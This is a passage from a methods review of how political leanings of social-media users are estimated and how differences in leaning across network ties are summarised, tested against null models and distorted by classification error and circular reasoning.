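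Training a classifier on users who were easy to classify did not make it reliable on other users. When Cohen and Ruths trained a classifier on one group and applied it to another, its accuracy was between 54% and 72%. In their introduction, they give an accuracy of 11% for a classifier trained on politicians and applied to undeclared users, but their results table contains no figure that low.

Accuracy may be even lower for the typical user, because the undeclared group included only people whose politics strangers could recognise from ten tweets. Newer language models may do better, but the tests by Lee and colleagues don't show whether they do, because the users tested had stated a party or posted in a partisan forum. This makes them more like the declared partisans than the undeclared users.

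Human readers also can't always tell which way a user leans. Conover and colleagues had people read tweets to check the two retweet groups. The readers couldn't judge the leaning of 11.1% of users in the left group and 5.4% in the right group. Of the remaining users, about 90% of the left group and 99% of the right group had the expected leaning. Agreement between independent readers, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.80 for the left and 0.82 for the right, but only 0.42 for "undecidable".

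Testing only on people who declare their politics can also unbalance the sample. In a check of 400 profiles, Conover and colleagues found that 38.7% of right-leaning users mentioned their politics, compared with 24.6% of left-leaning users. If the two sides were equally large, about 61% of the declared users would be on the right. A method that recognises right-leaning users better than left-leaning ones would then seem more accurate than it is.

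### Different methods on the same users

*Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* used the spatial model with retweets instead of follows. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with follow-based scores, which suggests that retweets and follows mostly give similar estimates for active political users. But as with the members of Congress, much of this correlation could come from a large gap between the two sides.

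Lahoti and colleagues compared several methods on the same 6,391 users. Splitting the follow network into two groups gave a purity of 0.867, and splitting the retweet network gave 0.844. Their joint method reached 0.925, and the similar method using only shared follows reached 0.928. For comparison, a rival method whose scores had almost no correlation with the follow-based ones still had a purity of 0.541.

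The joint method's purity was only 0.863 when measured instead against the average leaning of each user's news sources. Neither benchmark is a record of what the users believed, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the method's real accuracy.

A more recent comparison shows that methods can also differ in which posts they score. In *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) analysed 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 American presidential election, scoring them separately by the news outlets and by the politicians involved.

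| Type of post | Scored by news outlets | Scored by politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Links to outside sites | 61.2% | 4.6% |
| Links to Twitter pages | 13.6% | 59.1% |
| No links | 1.5% | 59.3% |

Switching from one method to the other therefore changes most of the data as well as the scale. Two studies of the same election could disagree just because one covers people who share news articles and the other covers people who retweet politicians.

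Li and colleagues also tracked whether users kept the same outlet-based score over time. They divided December 2019 to February 2021 into six periods of two or three months, averaged each user's outlet scores in each period, and sorted the averages into seven categories. The table leaves out the two furthest-left categories, which together held 7% of all monthly scores. Its middle column counts each user once for every month they were active.

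| Category | Share of all monthly scores | Users who stayed in the category in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 53% | 76% |
| Centre | 12% | 13% at first, 26% by the end |
| Right-leaning | 11% | 30% |
| Right | 13% | 51% |
| Extreme right | 4% | 17% |

Much of the movement between categories is probably noise, though some of it may be ideological change, which is how Li and colleagues interpret it. On average, 54% of centre users moved to the left-leaning category in the next period, which is about the same as that category's share of all monthly scores. Being in the centre therefore did little to predict a user's category a few months later. Someone who shares only two or three news links in a period can change category by sharing one link to a different outlet.

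Users' side was more stable than their exact category. Only 6.6% of left-leaning users moved to any of the right-hand categories in the next period, while 9.0% of users in the "right" category and 21.0% of right-leaning users crossed to the left. The higher figure for right-leaning users is expected, since they are closer to the dividing point. Like Barberá's scores for legislators, these scores therefore distinguish the two sides better than they measure how far someone leans.

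*Ideological Scaling of Social Media Users* found that social-media estimates combining text and network information could predict voting intentions better than models based on Vote Compass, an online questionnaire about voters' views. Better predictions of votes don't necessarily mean better estimates of people's positions on policy, because an intended vote is a choice of party, and the political accounts a person follows can reveal that choice quite directly.

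### Ageing reference lists

Most of these comparisons test the scores at one point in time, but follow-based scores depend on the positions of reference accounts, which can go out of date. Shen and colleagues note that later studies kept using a list of 1,186 political accounts with follower data from 2015. Shen and colleagues' own list uses data from late 2022. By then, the positions of prominent Democrats such as Joe Biden had moved about halfway towards 0.

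A change in a politician's audience alone can shift the politician's estimated position. Suppose a left-wing senator has 100,000 followers, with 80,000 on the left (−1) and 20,000 on the right (+1). Averaging the followers' positions gives the senator an estimate of −0.6. The senator then runs for president and gains another 100,000 followers, half from each side. With 130,000 followers now on the left and 70,000 on the right, the estimate moves to −0.3, even though the senator's views haven't changed. Real methods are more complicated, but they also infer a politician's position from who follows them.

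A researcher needs evidence beyond the follower data, such as votes or speeches, to distinguish this senator from one who became more moderate and attracted new supporters as a result.

If the list keeps the senator's old position of −0.6, people who recently followed the senator out of curiosity look more left-wing than they are. Updating the position to −0.3 reduces this error but makes long-standing supporters look more moderate than before, although they still follow the same person. Restricting the list to politicians whose audiences have changed little would reduce both errors, but it could leave out the best-known accounts, which may be the only ones many users follow.

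The same ambiguity affects ordinary users' scores. Using the method that combines follows and words, Shen and colleagues found that the average Republican participant moved from 1.36 in 2017 to 1.12 in 2022, while the average Democrat stayed at about −0.92. The researchers suggest that some Republicans became more moderate or more varied in their behaviour. But a Republican's score could also move towards the centre because the accounts they follow gained a broader audience.

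Correlation is a poor test of whether a scale is outdated. Shen and colleagues found that scores from different reference lists correlated highly and ranked users in much the same order, but had different centres and spreads. A study that keeps 0 as its dividing point could therefore put some people on the wrong side.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a dividing point that suits the scores instead of assuming it is 0. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) used an existing follow-based scale and classified users below 0 as liberal, above 1.2 as conservative, and in between as moderate. With these cutoffs, a user at +0.8 is a moderate, whereas a split at 0 would put them on the right.

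### Who receives no score

Follow-based methods can't score people who follow no political accounts, and such people are the majority. Wojcieszak and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,437,774 Twitter users and checked whether they followed any of 2,624 American politicians, commentators, journalists and news organisations. The results were:

- 59.6% followed none of them,
- 40.4% followed at least one,
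- 23% followed at least three, and
- 13%, or 180,203 users, received a score.

Lack of interest in politics seems to be the main reason. In the same sample, 70.7% of users followed at least one of 1,000 celebrities. Some users may have lived outside the United States and had less reason to follow American politicians, but Wojcieszak and colleagues report that their findings also held for 24,328 users they could confidently place in the country.

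The gap between 23% and 13% arose partly because the positions came from an earlier study with a narrower reference list. Some people followed several of the 2,624 accounts but too few of those with a known position. A new list could have made it possible to score more of these people, but not the 59.6% who followed none of the 2,624 accounts.

The 13% of users who have scores sent 86% of the retweets and quote tweets of the political accounts in the sample. Researchers can therefore use the scores to study most of the sharing of these accounts' posts, but not to estimate the political leanings of a typical user or of that user's contacts.

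Studies that follow the same people over time lose further accounts. Of the 1,176 participants in the experiment that Shen and colleagues revisited, 335 had deactivated their accounts or restricted access by 2022, and another 137 followed too few political accounts for a reliable score. The remaining 704 were 62% Democrats, while those excluded were evenly split between the parties. The excluded participants had also been less active on Twitter at the start, so the changes measured among the 704 may not apply to people who used the platform less or left it.

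## Ways to summarise leaning differences across edges

Once both ends of a tie have a score, the tie has a leaning difference. A large network can have millions of these differences, so researchers reduce them to a chart or a single number. The common summaries measure different things and can give opposite impressions of the same network.

A small invented network makes the summaries easier to compare. Six accounts have leanings of −0.8 (A), −0.6 (B), −0.1 (C), +0.1 (D), +0.6 (E) and +0.8 (F). Seven ties join them: AB, AC, BC, CD, DE, DF and EF. The three accounts on the left are all tied to one another, as are the three on the right, and CD connects the two sides. For now, the ties have no direction and the leanings contain no errors.

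In the table, d is the absolute leaning difference across a tie, w is the tie's strength (1 for every tie here), and m is the number of ties. Of the m ties, c cross the dividing point at 0 and s stay on one side. The mean μ and variance V are taken over the ends of ties, so an account with three ties counts three times.

| Summary | Formula | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | Σd / m | How far apart are connected accounts on average? | 0.43 |
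| Mean squared difference | Σd² / m | The same, with extra weight on large gaps | 0.229 |
| Disagreement | Σwd² | How much difference do all the ties contain in total? | 1.60 |
| Cross-cutting share | c / m | What fraction of ties cross the dividing point? | 14% |
| E–I index | (c − s) / m | Do ties across the dividing point outnumber ties within a side? | −0.71 |
| Assortativity | Σ(xᵢ − μ)(xⱼ − μ) / (mV) | Does the leaning at one end help predict the leaning at the other? | 0.61 |

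### Distances between connected accounts

A histogram of d keeps the most information. Here, three ties span 0.2, two span 0.5 and two span 0.7. Aslay and colleagues print a histogram like this for each of their networks, next to a histogram of the accounts' leanings. The differences are hard to interpret without the leanings. If leanings are spread evenly from −1 to +1 and ties form at random, 44% of ties will span less than 0.5, so a large share of small differences is not evidence of sorting on its own. If half the accounts are near −0.7 and half near +0.7, random ties produce one hump near 0 and another near 1.4, and sorting shrinks the second hump.

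The mean absolute difference is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the leanings. Squaring the differences gives large ones more weight. AC and DF, the two edges with the largest differences, account for 47% of the total absolute difference but 61% of the total squared difference.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, multiply each squared difference by the strength of the tie and call the sum the network disagreement index. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, call the same sum disagreement and apply it to the opinions people eventually settle on in a model of social influence. Both papers use opinions from 0 to 1. On that scale, the total for the six accounts would be 0.40 instead of 1.60. The total also grows with the number of ties, so researchers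 need to divide it by m to compare networks of different sizes.

It is unclear whether a high total is bad. Dandekar and colleagues treat an increase as polarising because they think each difference strains relations between two connected people. But they acknowledge that two opposed factions with few ties between them would have a low total, as with the distance score described earlier. Their alternative index adds up the squared differences between all pairs of accounts, connected or not, which gives 12.12 here. This index would be high for the opposed factions, but it does not depend on who is connected.

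Musco and colleagues measure polarisation as the sum of the squared distances between each leaning and the average leaning, which is 2.02 for the six leanings. This equals the all-pairs total, 12.12, divided by the number of accounts. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) divides by the number of accounts again to get the ordinary variance, 0.34. The "polarisation" of the same six leanings can therefore be 12.12, 2.02 or 0.34, depending on the convention.

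A review by Li and Zhao (2021), *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement*, also covers an index that adds polarisation to disagreement, with an adjustable weight on disagreement. With equal weights, the six accounts score 2.02 + 1.60 = 3.62. Polarisation is a sum over accounts and disagreement is a sum over ties, so disagreement makes up more of the index in a network with many ties per account, even if the typical gap across a tie is no wider.

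### Cross-cutting ties and the E–I index

The only cross-cutting tie in the example, CD, has a leaning difference of just 0.2, while four ties between accounts on the same side have differences of 0.5 or more. Moving the dividing point from 0 to −0.2 puts C on the right, so AC and BC become cross-cutting and CD no longer is. This doubles the share of cross-cutting ties from 14% to 29%.

The E–I index compares external ties, which cross between groups, with internal ties, which stay within one. It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. It equals twice the cross-cutting share minus 1, so it adds no information beyond that share. Papers define the index differently. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) gives the formula as external ties divided by internal ties, which would be 0.17 here, but lists its range as −1 to 1.

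Both the cross-cutting share and the E–I index depend on the sizes of the groups. For the random network described earlier, in which 80% of accounts lean left, the E–I index is −0.36, which looks like sorting. The adaptive E–I index corrects for this by using densities, the fractions of possible ties that exist:

(average density within sides − density between sides) / (average density within sides + density between sides)

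The adaptive index is 0 for the random network with an 80–20 split. In the six-account network, all possible ties within each side exist, but only one of the nine possible ties between the sides does, so the adaptive index is 0.80. Its sign is the reverse of the ordinary index's, so more separation gives a higher score.

In a country with several parties, a researcher can count the ties between people with different opinions instead of choosing a dividing point. In *A Multi-Opinion Based Method for Quantifying Polarization on Social Networks*, Singh, Iyengar and Kaur (2022) give less weight to ties that involve rare opinions, then calculate 1 minus twice the weighted share of ties between unlike opinions, replacing negative results with 0. They calculate this separately for ties within and between the network's communities, then average the two results, weighting each by the total weight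 of its ties. They treat opinions and communities separately because a tightly connected community can contain people who disagree.

Setting negative scores to 0 can hide sorting when there are many opinions. With four equally common opinions and random ties, 75% of ties join people who disagree. If sorting brought this down to 50%, the score would still be 0. Scoring ties within and between communities separately can also change the result. If the two sides in the six-account network are also its communities, ties within communities score 1 and the tie between them scores 0, for an average of 0.86. Scoring all seven ties together would give 0.71.

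### Assortativity and neighbours' leanings

Assortativity is the correlation between the leanings of connected accounts. It is 1 if connected accounts always have the same leaning, and about 0 in a large network with random ties.

A plot of each account's leaning against the average leaning of its neighbours shows where on the scale the sorting occurs.

| Account | Own leaning | Average leaning of neighbours |
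|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.35 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.45 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.43 |
| D | +0.1 | +0.43 |
| E | +0.6 | +0.45 |
| F | +0.8 | +0.35 |

The points form two groups, one with both values negative and the other with both positive. C and D have nearly the same leaning, but C's neighbours are on the opposite side from D's, which no single number in the first table shows.

The correlation in this plot is 0.82, well above the assortativity of 0.61, because averaging over neighbours removes much of the variation between individual ties. A study that reports the plot's correlation will therefore seem to find more sorting than one that reports assortativity from the same data. However, the slope of the best-fitting line through the plot equals the assortativity if each account is weighted by its number of ties.

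The average leaning of a person's neighbours, like that of the outlets the person shares, can hide a mixture of left and right, so it helps to plot the spread as well.

### How spread and sorting combine

The mean squared difference depends on both the spread of leanings and the sorting of ties. To see how, pick a tie at random and toss a coin to decide which end to call x and which to call y. Both then have mean μ and variance V, and their correlation is the assortativity, r. Subtracting μ from both ends doesn't change the gap, so

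average of (x − y)² = average of ((x − μ) − (y − μ))² = V + V − 2rV = 2V(1 − r)

In the example, V is 0.29 and r is 0.606, so the result is 2 × 0.29 × 0.394 = 0.229, which matches the table. The variance over accounts, 0.34, would not work in this formula. It is larger than V because the two most moderate accounts, C and D, have the most ties.

A change in the mean squared difference is ambiguous because the formula depends on both V and assortativity, r. Suppose V doubles to 0.58 while r rises from 0.61 to 0.80. Leanings are now further apart and ties are more sorted, but the mean squared difference is still 0.229. A population with V of only 0.11 and completely unsorted ties would have the same value. Reporting V and r separately avoids this problem.

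The spread of leanings can differ greatly between networks. In a Twitter network about abortion that Aslay and colleagues used, the average leaning was 0.02 and the average squared leaning was 0.80. In one about the iPhone, where leanings measure people's side in a product debate, the figures were 0.87 and 0.90. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or about 0.80 for abortion and 0.14 for the iPhone. If accounts formed ties at random, the mean squared difference would be about 1.6 in the abortion network and 0.3 in the iPhone network. We would therefore learn little about who connects with whom by comparing the raw differences between these networks.

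Replacing leanings with party labels also changes the spread. If every account in the example moves to −1 or +1 on its own side, the mean absolute difference falls from 0.43 to 0.29, because six of the seven ties now join accounts with the same value. The mean squared difference rises from 0.23 to 0.57, because the remaining tie now joins −1 to +1. Assortativity rises to 0.71, which is the E–I index with its sign reversed. This equality always holds when there are only two labels and each side has the same number of tie ends.

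### Weighting, direction and repeated retweets

The cross-cutting share in the example is 14% when every tie counts equally, but 11% when every account does. C and D each have one cross-cutting tie out of three, and the other four accounts have none, so the average across accounts is (1/3 + 1/3)/6. This average describes a typical user's contacts rather than the network's connections as a whole. In real networks the gap between the two measures can be much larger, because a few accounts may have thousands of ties.

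Stępień and colleagues propose an account-based measure, network-weighted distance, that extends beyond direct contacts. From each account, they take random walks of a set number of steps and average the absolute difference between the leanings of the first and last accounts. With one step, this is the average difference between an account and its neighbours, which is 0.42 in the example. With the three steps they use, the average rises to 0.47 because some walks reach the other side.

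The direction of a tie affects whose contacts count as diverse, though not the size of the gap across the tie. Suppose C follows D, D does not follow back, and all the other ties are mutual. Now one of the 13 follows (8%) is cross-cutting. If the cross-cutting share is instead calculated for each user, among the accounts they follow, the average across users is 6%, and only C has a share above zero.

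With directed ties, a researcher can also use signed differences, such as the leaning of the followed account minus that of the follower. Their average indicates whether people tend to follow accounts to the left or right of themselves. Followers and followed accounts may have different averages and variances, so the formula for the mean squared difference becomes the sum of the two variances, minus twice the covariance, plus the squared difference between the two averages.

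Repeated retweets can greatly change the cross-cutting share while barely affecting the mean absolute difference. Suppose the ties are retweets, and one pair of accounts has 20 while every other pair has one. The cross-cutting share falls to 4% if the busy pair is A and B, and rises to 77% if it is C and D. The mean absolute difference is 0.26 in both cases because both pairs are 0.2 apart. Salloum and colleagues counted each connected pair once and report that removing the repeats had little effect on their scores, but their measures use groups rather than distances.

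### Measures that need only groups

Some measures need only a division of the accounts into groups. Modularity is the share of ties within groups minus the share expected if each account kept its number of ties but connected at random. With the left and right sides as the groups, six of the seven ties are within groups and the expected share is one half, so modularity is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36.

Random-walk controversy measures how easily posts might travel between two sides. An imaginary walker starts on one side and follows random ties until it reaches an influencer, one of the best-connected accounts on either side. The score is

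P(left to left) × P(right to right) − P(left to right) × P(right to left)

where P(left to right), for example, is the probability that a walk starting on the left ends at an influencer on the right. With one influencer per side in the example, the influencers are C and D. Every walk that starts on the left ends at C, and every walk that starts on the right ends at D. The score is 1, the maximum, even though C and D are connected.

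Measures based on groups detected from the ties are useful when leanings are unavailable, but the groups may not be political. Stępień and colleagues showed this by rewiring call and text networks of about 190 students. They increasingly connected students whose parents had similar incomes, without changing anyone's views or number of ties. The modularity of the detected groups rose sharply, although income was only weakly related to the views in the survey. Income sorting explained 65–80% of the variation in modularity. Measures that used the students' views mostly stayed flat.

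### Comparison with chance

The average difference in leaning is 0.43 across the actual ties, compared with 0.79 across all 15 possible pairs of the six accounts. Of all possible pairs, 60% are on opposite sides, a far larger share than among the actual ties.

A null model also shows how much such a figure varies by chance. One kind keeps the network fixed and shuffles the leanings among the accounts. The average over all shuffles equals the all-pairs average. The six leanings in this network can be placed in 90 distinct ways, and the actual placement has the lowest mean absolute difference, so the probability of a value this low by chance is 1 in 90. But nine of the 90 placements have only one cross-cutting tie, so the probability of a cross-cutting share this low is 1 in 10. The cross-cutting share misses some of the evidence of sorting because it ignores the distances between leanings.

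The other common null model keeps the leanings in place and rewires the ties. Preti, Gionis and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*, describe the standard step, a double edge swap, which exchanges the ends of two ties. For example, replacing AB and EF with AF and BE leaves every account with the same number of ties, but raises the mean absolute difference from 0.43 to 0.77 and the number of cross-cutting ties from one to three. Many such swaps produce a random network from the configuration model, the set of all networks in which every account has its original number of ties.

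Shuffling and rewiring give different baselines when activity is related to leaning. Shuffling can give the moderates' three ties to someone at −0.8, while rewiring keeps each account's leaning and activity unchanged. In a large network, rewiring brings assortativity to about 0, so the expected mean squared difference is 2V. The actual value divided by this baseline is 1 − r, so assortativity already includes a comparison with rewired ties.

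Neither method accounts for other reasons why people connect, such as living near each other. If regions differ politically, connected people will have more similar leanings than in either null model, even if nobody chooses contacts by politics.

*Polaris* provides a stricter null model, which also preserves the number of ties within each group and between each pair of groups. In the example, the ties AB and CD can be replaced with AD and a second BC tie, because repeated ties can represent repeated retweets. This swap leaves one cross-cutting tie but raises the mean absolute difference from 0.43 to 0.57. Researchers can use such swaps to test whether connected accounts are close in leaning even after accounting for the number of ties within and between the two sides.

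### How much of a score random networks reproduce

Salloum and colleagues tested eight group-based measures, including modularity, the E–I index and random-walk controversy, on 203 Twitter networks, most of them from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election. They compared each network with three kinds of random network. The first kept the total number of ties, the second kept each account's number of ties, and the third also kept the pattern of connections between accounts with many ties and accounts with few.

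Random networks reproduced much of the measured polarisation. A network about a British election debate had a random-walk controversy score of 0.57, and its randomly rewired versions averaged 0.27. A network about a Finnish law on transgender rights scored 0.68, lower than the 0.74 average of its rewired versions. For four measures, including modularity and the E–I index, random networks with the same numbers of accounts and ties reproduced most of the score. For the other four, random networks usually did so if they also kept each account's number of ties.

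Subtracting the average score of the rewired networks made the measures better at separating polarised networks from the rest. Salloum and colleagues tested each score on networks that people had labelled as polarised or not, using a Gini coefficient on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original scores had coefficients between 0.20 and 0.53, and the subtraction raised them by 38% to 220%. The labels were fairly rough, since the researchers counted every network with "election" in a hashtag as polarised, but they didn't depend on the scores being tested.

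Salloum and colleagues used an algorithm to split each network into two groups with few ties between them, and split every random network again in the same way. Such algorithms find two groups even in random networks, so these results don't mean that random ties would reproduce most leaning differences. If leanings come from another source and stay with their accounts, the groups can't be redrawn to fit the random ties. *Polaris* supports this distinction with 11 networks that had fixed group labels. Ordinary rewiring removed most of the assortativity between groups, including in networks about abortion and Obamacare where it had been 0.95.

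Random-walk controversy can be too high even with fixed labels. In their paper on *DSP*, Preti and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 random networks of 10,000 accounts with randomly assigned sides, and still got positive scores. They traced the bias to walks that start at an influencer, because these walks end immediately on the side where they started. Excluding influencers as starting points removed the bias. It is negligible with ten influencers among thousands of accounts, but can be large in small networks.

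Preti and colleagues also object to subtracting a random baseline afterwards, because different null models give different baselines and it is unclear whether to keep the groups fixed or find them again. Their own measure treats every account, not just influencers, as a possible source of information. It compares how much information accounts receive from their own side and from the other side, with weights chosen so that the expected score is 0 when both ties and sides are random. This makes the baseline explicit, but it still requires choosing a null model, since 0 is the expected score for one particular kind of random network.

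Another option is to subtract the random average and divide by the standard deviation of the random scores, which gives a z-score. *Agent-based Modeling* reports both versions for modularity, using 20 rewired networks at each step of a simulation. It attributes the excess over the random average to sorting by opinion. But the groups come from the ties alone, so in a real network the excess could equally reflect sorting by region or age. A z-score measures how confidently one can rule out chance, not how strong the sorting is. Random scores vary less in larger networks, so a huge network with slight sorting can have a higher z-score than a small one that is almost completely divided.

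## How errors and circular reasoning change the measured differences

The summaries above treat every leaning as exact, but real scores contain errors, and one wrong score affects the measured differences across all of that account's ties. Whether errors make a network look more mixed or more sorted depends largely on whether connected accounts tend to have the same errors.

### Independent errors

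Suppose each score is the true leaning plus a random error with mean 0 and variance e², unrelated to the leaning or to anyone else's error. The estimated gap across a tie is then the true gap plus the difference between two errors. After squaring and averaging, the variances of the two errors add up:

average squared gap between scores = average squared gap between true leanings + 2e²

Independent errors therefore make connected accounts look further apart. They also lower assortativity. The errors at the two ends of a tie have nothing in common, so the covariance across ties stays the same, but the variance of the scores grows from V to V + e²:

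estimated assortativity = r × V/(V + e²)

The fraction V/(V + e²) is the reliability, the share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences. In the six-account network, V is 0.29. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of a person with four news links, the reliability is 0.88 and the assortativity falls from 0.61 to 0.53. The mean squared difference rises from 0.23 to 0.31.

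Random error in the scores lowers the estimated assortativity, and dividing the estimate by the scores' reliability corrects for this. To estimate the reliability, a researcher can split the reference accounts into two random halves and score every user from each half. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, the full score has a reliability of about 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75. This method can't detect errors shared by both halves, such as those caused by a regional loyalty that influences everything a person follows.

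Estimation errors distort small leaning differences the most. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, two accounts with identical leanings look 0.23 apart on average, while two accounts 1.4 apart still look about 1.4 apart. A histogram of leaning differences therefore loses much of its peak near 0, where ties between the most like-minded accounts should appear.

### Errors near the dividing point

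A small scoring error can change a tie's category. If a method scores C at +0.1 instead of −0.1, the number of cross-cutting ties rises from one to two of seven, as it did when the dividing point moved to −0.2. The mean absolute difference rises only from 0.43 to 0.46.

When scores merely place accounts on a side, a tie changes category if exactly one of its ends has the wrong label. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). (Two wrong labels cancel out.) A true cross-cutting share q then appears as

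q + (1 − 2q) × 2p(1 − p)

If 10% of users are misclassified and 10% of ties are truly cross-cutting, 18% of ties change category, and the measured cross-cutting share is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.18 = 24.4%. The share rises because a sorted network has many more ties within sides than across them, so errors add more ties to the cross-cutting category than they remove. At the 68% accuracy that Cohen and Ruths measured for undeclared users, the same network would appear to have 44.8% cross-cutting ties, close to the 50% expected if ties formed at random in a network with two equal sides.

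A researcher who knows p can solve the formula for q, but the answer is sensitive to p. If the measured share is 24.4%, an error rate of 8% implies a true share of 13.7%, and an error rate of 12% implies 5.7%. At 15%, the formula gives a negative share. Uncertainty between 8% and 12% is realistic, because Cohen and Ruths's study had 262 undeclared users, and an error rate of 10% estimated from that many test accounts would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

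The formula also assumes the same error rate for everyone. With continuous scores, most accounts that are put on the wrong side are near the dividing point. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, C's estimated score falls on the wrong side 31% of the time and A's almost never does. The expected cross-cutting share in the six-account network is then 26%, but the formula gives 31% when it uses the average error rate.

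### Correcting for unequal error rates

Error rates can also differ between the two groups. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2018) handles this with a table of nine probabilities. Each is the chance that a tie of one kind (within group a, within group b or between them) will be measured as a given one of the three kinds. Multiplying the true shares by this table gives the measured shares, and multiplying the measured shares by the table's inverse recovers the true ones. When both groups have the same error rate, the result for cross-cutting ties reduces to the formula above.

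Unequal error rates can create a difference between the sides where none exists. Shen and colleagues' follow-based scores put 18% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans on the wrong side. Suppose a network has 45% of its ties among Democrats, 45% among Republicans and 10% between them. With those error rates, the measured shares would be 32%, 39% and 30%. Republicans would seem more inward-looking than Democrats, although the two are equally so.

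Berry and colleagues tested the correction on simulated networks of 10,000 accounts in which a 20% minority strongly preferred ties to its own members. They measured homophily with Coleman's index, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 when a group has ties only to itself. The true value was 0.42 on average. When a classifier mislabelled 20% of accounts, the uncorrected estimate was too low by about 0.35 and so missed most of the homophily. Tripling the sample hardly helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from mislabelling.

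After correction, the average error was close to zero, but individual estimates varied more. The correction multiplies the variance of the estimated group size by 1.56 at an error rate of 10% and by 2.78 at 20%. At 30%, the corrected share of ties within the minority was typically further from the truth than the uncorrected share. The correction also requires a known error rate that is the same in the labelled sample as in the whole network, which is a strong assumption when the labelled accounts are politicians or declared partisans.

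*Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) extends the idea to any number of groups and to paths of several ties. It also tabulates how predicted labels relate to true ones, and finds that the match between the two limits the homophily measurable from the predicted labels.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (Papachristou and Kleinberg, 2025) calculates how label errors change the disparity measured in a network of American political blogs from 2004. In the paper's model, each blog has a private opinion and settles on a compromise between it and its neighbours' opinions. Disparity compares the outcome due to the liberal blogs' private opinions with the outcome due to the conservative blogs'. With correct labels, the disparity was 1, ten times the polarisation of the settled opinions. When each label had a 10% chance of being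 wrong, the disparity fell to about six times the polarisation.

The reason is the same as for ties. If a pair of blogs counts as +1 when their labels match and −1 when they don't, independent errors multiply the average for any pair by (1 − 2p)², where p is the chance that a label is wrong. This factor is 0.64 when p is 10%, and it also applies to the E–I index, which shrinks from −0.80 to −0.51 in the example with 10% cross-cutting ties. Disparity reflects whose opinions drive an outcome, not how far apart connected accounts are, so the blog figures don't transfer directly to leaning differences. They show, however, that an error rate many researchers would accept can remove about a third of a network measure.

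### Errors that connected accounts share

When researchers infer leanings from ties, errors are unlikely to be independent. If a senator's estimated position is too far left, the scores of all the senator's followers shift left, and many of those followers may know one another. Papachristou and Kleinberg also trained a classifier on features derived from the blogs' links. Because the classifier's errors were not independent, they let the agreement between each pair of labels vary within a range instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor.

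If the errors at the two ends of a tie have a correlation of c, the mean squared difference rises by only 2e²(1 − c), because subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part of the error. Measured assortativity becomes (rV + ce²)/(V + e²), which is too high when c is greater than r.

Methods that pull each account's score towards its contacts' leanings, as label spreading does, can make gaps look smaller than they are. For example, Ivo, the invented user with a single retweet, received the same score as Fay, the person he retweeted, so the measured gap between them was zero whatever Ivo believed.

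The table compares three kinds of error in the six-account network. The independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their column gives averages, and its assortativity comes from the formula for large networks. In the last column, each score is halfway between the account's true leaning and the average leaning of its neighbours.

| Summary | True leanings | C moved to +0.1 | Independent errors | Scores pulled towards neighbours |
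|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Cross-cutting share | 14% | 29% | 26% | 14% |
| Assortativity | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

In the last column, the gap between C and D grows from 0.20 to 0.53 because each moves towards its own side. The method brings like-minded contacts closer together and pushes apart the two moderates who connect the sides.

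The same procedure can make a network look politically sorted when it isn't. In a large random network where everyone has ten ties and leanings are unrelated to ties, moving each score halfway to the neighbours' average gives an assortativity of about 0.18. Ann's and Ben's scores become correlated because half of hers now comes from her contacts, including Ben, and half of his comes from his contacts, including Ann.

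Shared errors can also make homophily look too weak. *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) found that this happens when a classifier makes similar errors about connected accounts. The paper's classifiers predict each account's group from its own features, so the errors come from what those features fail to reveal. Suppose two friends are both conservative but post mostly about fishing, and a classifier gives each a 55% probability of being conservative. Multiplying the probabilities gives only a 30% chance that both are. By contrast, a method that uses the tie between two accounts to estimate their leanings can make them look more similar than they are.

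In simulations with 4,000 accounts, Berry and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers underestimated homophily by 5–10%. Accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the bias. One model classified 85.9% of accounts correctly and underestimated homophily by about 7.5%, while another classified 86.7% correctly and underestimated it by about 2.5%. The bias disappeared when people chose contacts by the same feature the classifier used, because the classifier then captured everything that influenced who connected with whom.

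*Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, describes a case in which a classifier overestimates homophily even though it doesn't use ties as input. This can happen when it underestimates group membership among well-connected accounts and overestimates it among the rest. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how errors relate to the network, which accuracy doesn't measure.

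### The circularity objection

Barberá used the spatial following model to study the 2012 presidential campaign and found that 85% of retweets connected users with similar positions. A critic could object that this finding is circular, because the study assumes people choose like-minded sources.

Barberá replies that retweets don't simply repeat the follow data, since 33% of the users who retweeted Barack Obama did not follow him.

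If following and retweeting were the same act, the result would be true by definition. The Obama figures rule this out, since only two-thirds of those who retweeted him also followed him. But those follows helped determine the retweeters' scores. If two-thirds of all retweets were like-minded by construction and the rest were split evenly between the two sides, the like-minded share would be about 83%, close to the published 85%. The Obama figures alone can't exclude this possibility.

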